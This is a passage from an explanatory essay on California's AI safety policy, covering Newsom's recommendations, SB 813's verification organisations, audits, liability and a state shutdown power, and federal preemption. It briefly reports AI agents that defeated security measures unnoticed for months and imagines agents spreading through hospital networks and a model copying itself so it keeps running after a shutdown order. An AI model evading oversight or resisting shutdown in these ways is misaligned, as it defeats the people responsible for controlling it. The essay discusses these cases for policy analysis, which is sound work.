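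Four outside experts advised on the recommendations: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Alondra Nelson, who once ran the White House science office; Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who had advised the federal AI Safety Institute; and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar. In 2023 Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had proposed that governments license private regulators to oversee AI companies and hold those regulators to public goals. SB 813's verification organisations resemble these private regulators, though they review and recommend rather than regulate.

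Much of this goes further than SB 1047, which would have left developers to write their own safety protocols. Newsom asked for evidence when he vetoed that bill, and by September 2026 he had some. His order cited agents that had defeated security measures, sometimes without anyone noticing for months. This supports the argument that disclosure can lead to stronger rules, although the most influential disclosures were voluntary.

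The recommendations are not law. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reported that safety advocates supported them and that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra had promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January. Even if the legislature acted quickly, it would have to wait for verification organisations and auditors to be in place. Newsom's order gives the state until May 2027 to publish the criteria for becoming a verification organisation, and until December 2027 to start work under the law on auditors. Building up the state's ability to evaluate models itself, as the Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues urged, would also take time.

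### Where the two groups part

Lawyers and safety advocates both want someone outside the company to check its claims. Nathan Calvin of Encode favoured audits, and Bonta's complaint is largely about promises that nobody outside OpenAI could test. The two groups may differ over who should do this. A lawyer will distrust an auditor the company chooses and pays, but a safety advocate may accept one who understands the models, since METR's reviewers found faults in Anthropic's reports without any official status.

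The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) doubted that private checkers were the best choice. It assessed a framework built around compulsory pre-release evaluation of models by CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre. It argued that, with only about five frontier laboratories to cover, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a private profession built from nothing. It also noted that CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The rule's effectiveness would therefore depend on CAISI's budget. If each evaluation takes a team six weeks, CAISI has two teams, and five companies plan to release a model in the same month, three of the models would have to wait, and their developers might be free to release them unevaluated.

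Bonta's view is that ordinary legal liability already applies to AI. He compared AI models to cars and toys, saying that the law forbids anyone to "build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards". Advocates who focus on outcomes are sometimes willing to bargain over liability. Arnold and Llerena's proposal to let companies remove names from incident reports is a small concession of this kind. An early version of SB 813 went further. It would have given developers a defence against some injury lawsuits if an approved organisation had certified their model. That might have persuaded more companies to submit to checks, but someone hurt by a certified model could have lost the chance of compensation. SB 53 left liability for harm unchanged, so its supporters could avoid this argument.

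**Shutdown.** Bonta wants a judge to hear both sides and then stop OpenAI's risky testing. The November recommendations would let the state order a shutdown immediately. If agents are spreading through hospital networks, a hearing in three weeks would come too late, and a lawyer would probably concede that officials must act first. The lawyer would still want the official to give reasons and a court to review the order within days. A safety advocate would worry that a model that has copied itself to computers elsewhere may keep running after its developer obeys the order. One statute could address both concerns, so this disagreement looks easier to settle than the one over liability.

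A court order pausing OpenAI's testing would bind only OpenAI, so its rivals could continue the same kind of testing and might gain from the delay. A cap on recursive self-improvement would apply to every developer in the state, whether or not it had done anything wrong. Safety advocates who expect rapid progress want such a cap because they fear a race. People who base their case for regulation on duties and breaches may find it hard to justify stopping a company that has broken no rule and hurt nobody. Supporters of disclosure also disagree among themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan, who signed the joint statement in *Asterisk*, had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that governments should make society more resilient to AI's failures instead of trying to restrict who can build it.

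### Federal pressure on state laws

These arguments are mostly about state law, which Congress could override. Industry groups and the White House have wanted it to, arguing that differing state rules slow American companies down. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for up to ten years. Its supporters tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025) announced that 36 state attorneys general from both parties had written to oppose the attempt, and Congress left the provision out.

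In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on national AI policy, directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 took effect three weeks later as planned. The White House sent Congress recommendations for a national framework in March 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that states continued to pass AI laws despite the federal approach. New York and Illinois completed theirs in 2026.

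By mid-November Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI bill, although Barmann reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported one. Newsom asked Congress and the president to adopt California's framework, or at least to treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling". If federal law set only a minimum, Illinois could keep its audits and California could add a shutdown power. A ceiling would stop either state from requiring more than Congress did, even if Congress required only published safety plans.

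A ceiling might affect the two groups differently. Bonta sued OpenAI under laws that apply to every business, so a federal act that overrode only state rules written for AI developers could still allow such lawsuits. It would be more likely to remove requirements for incident reports and audits, along with SB 53's protections for safety staff. The state could then still sue a developer for endangering the public, but it would have fewer ways to learn of the danger beforehand.
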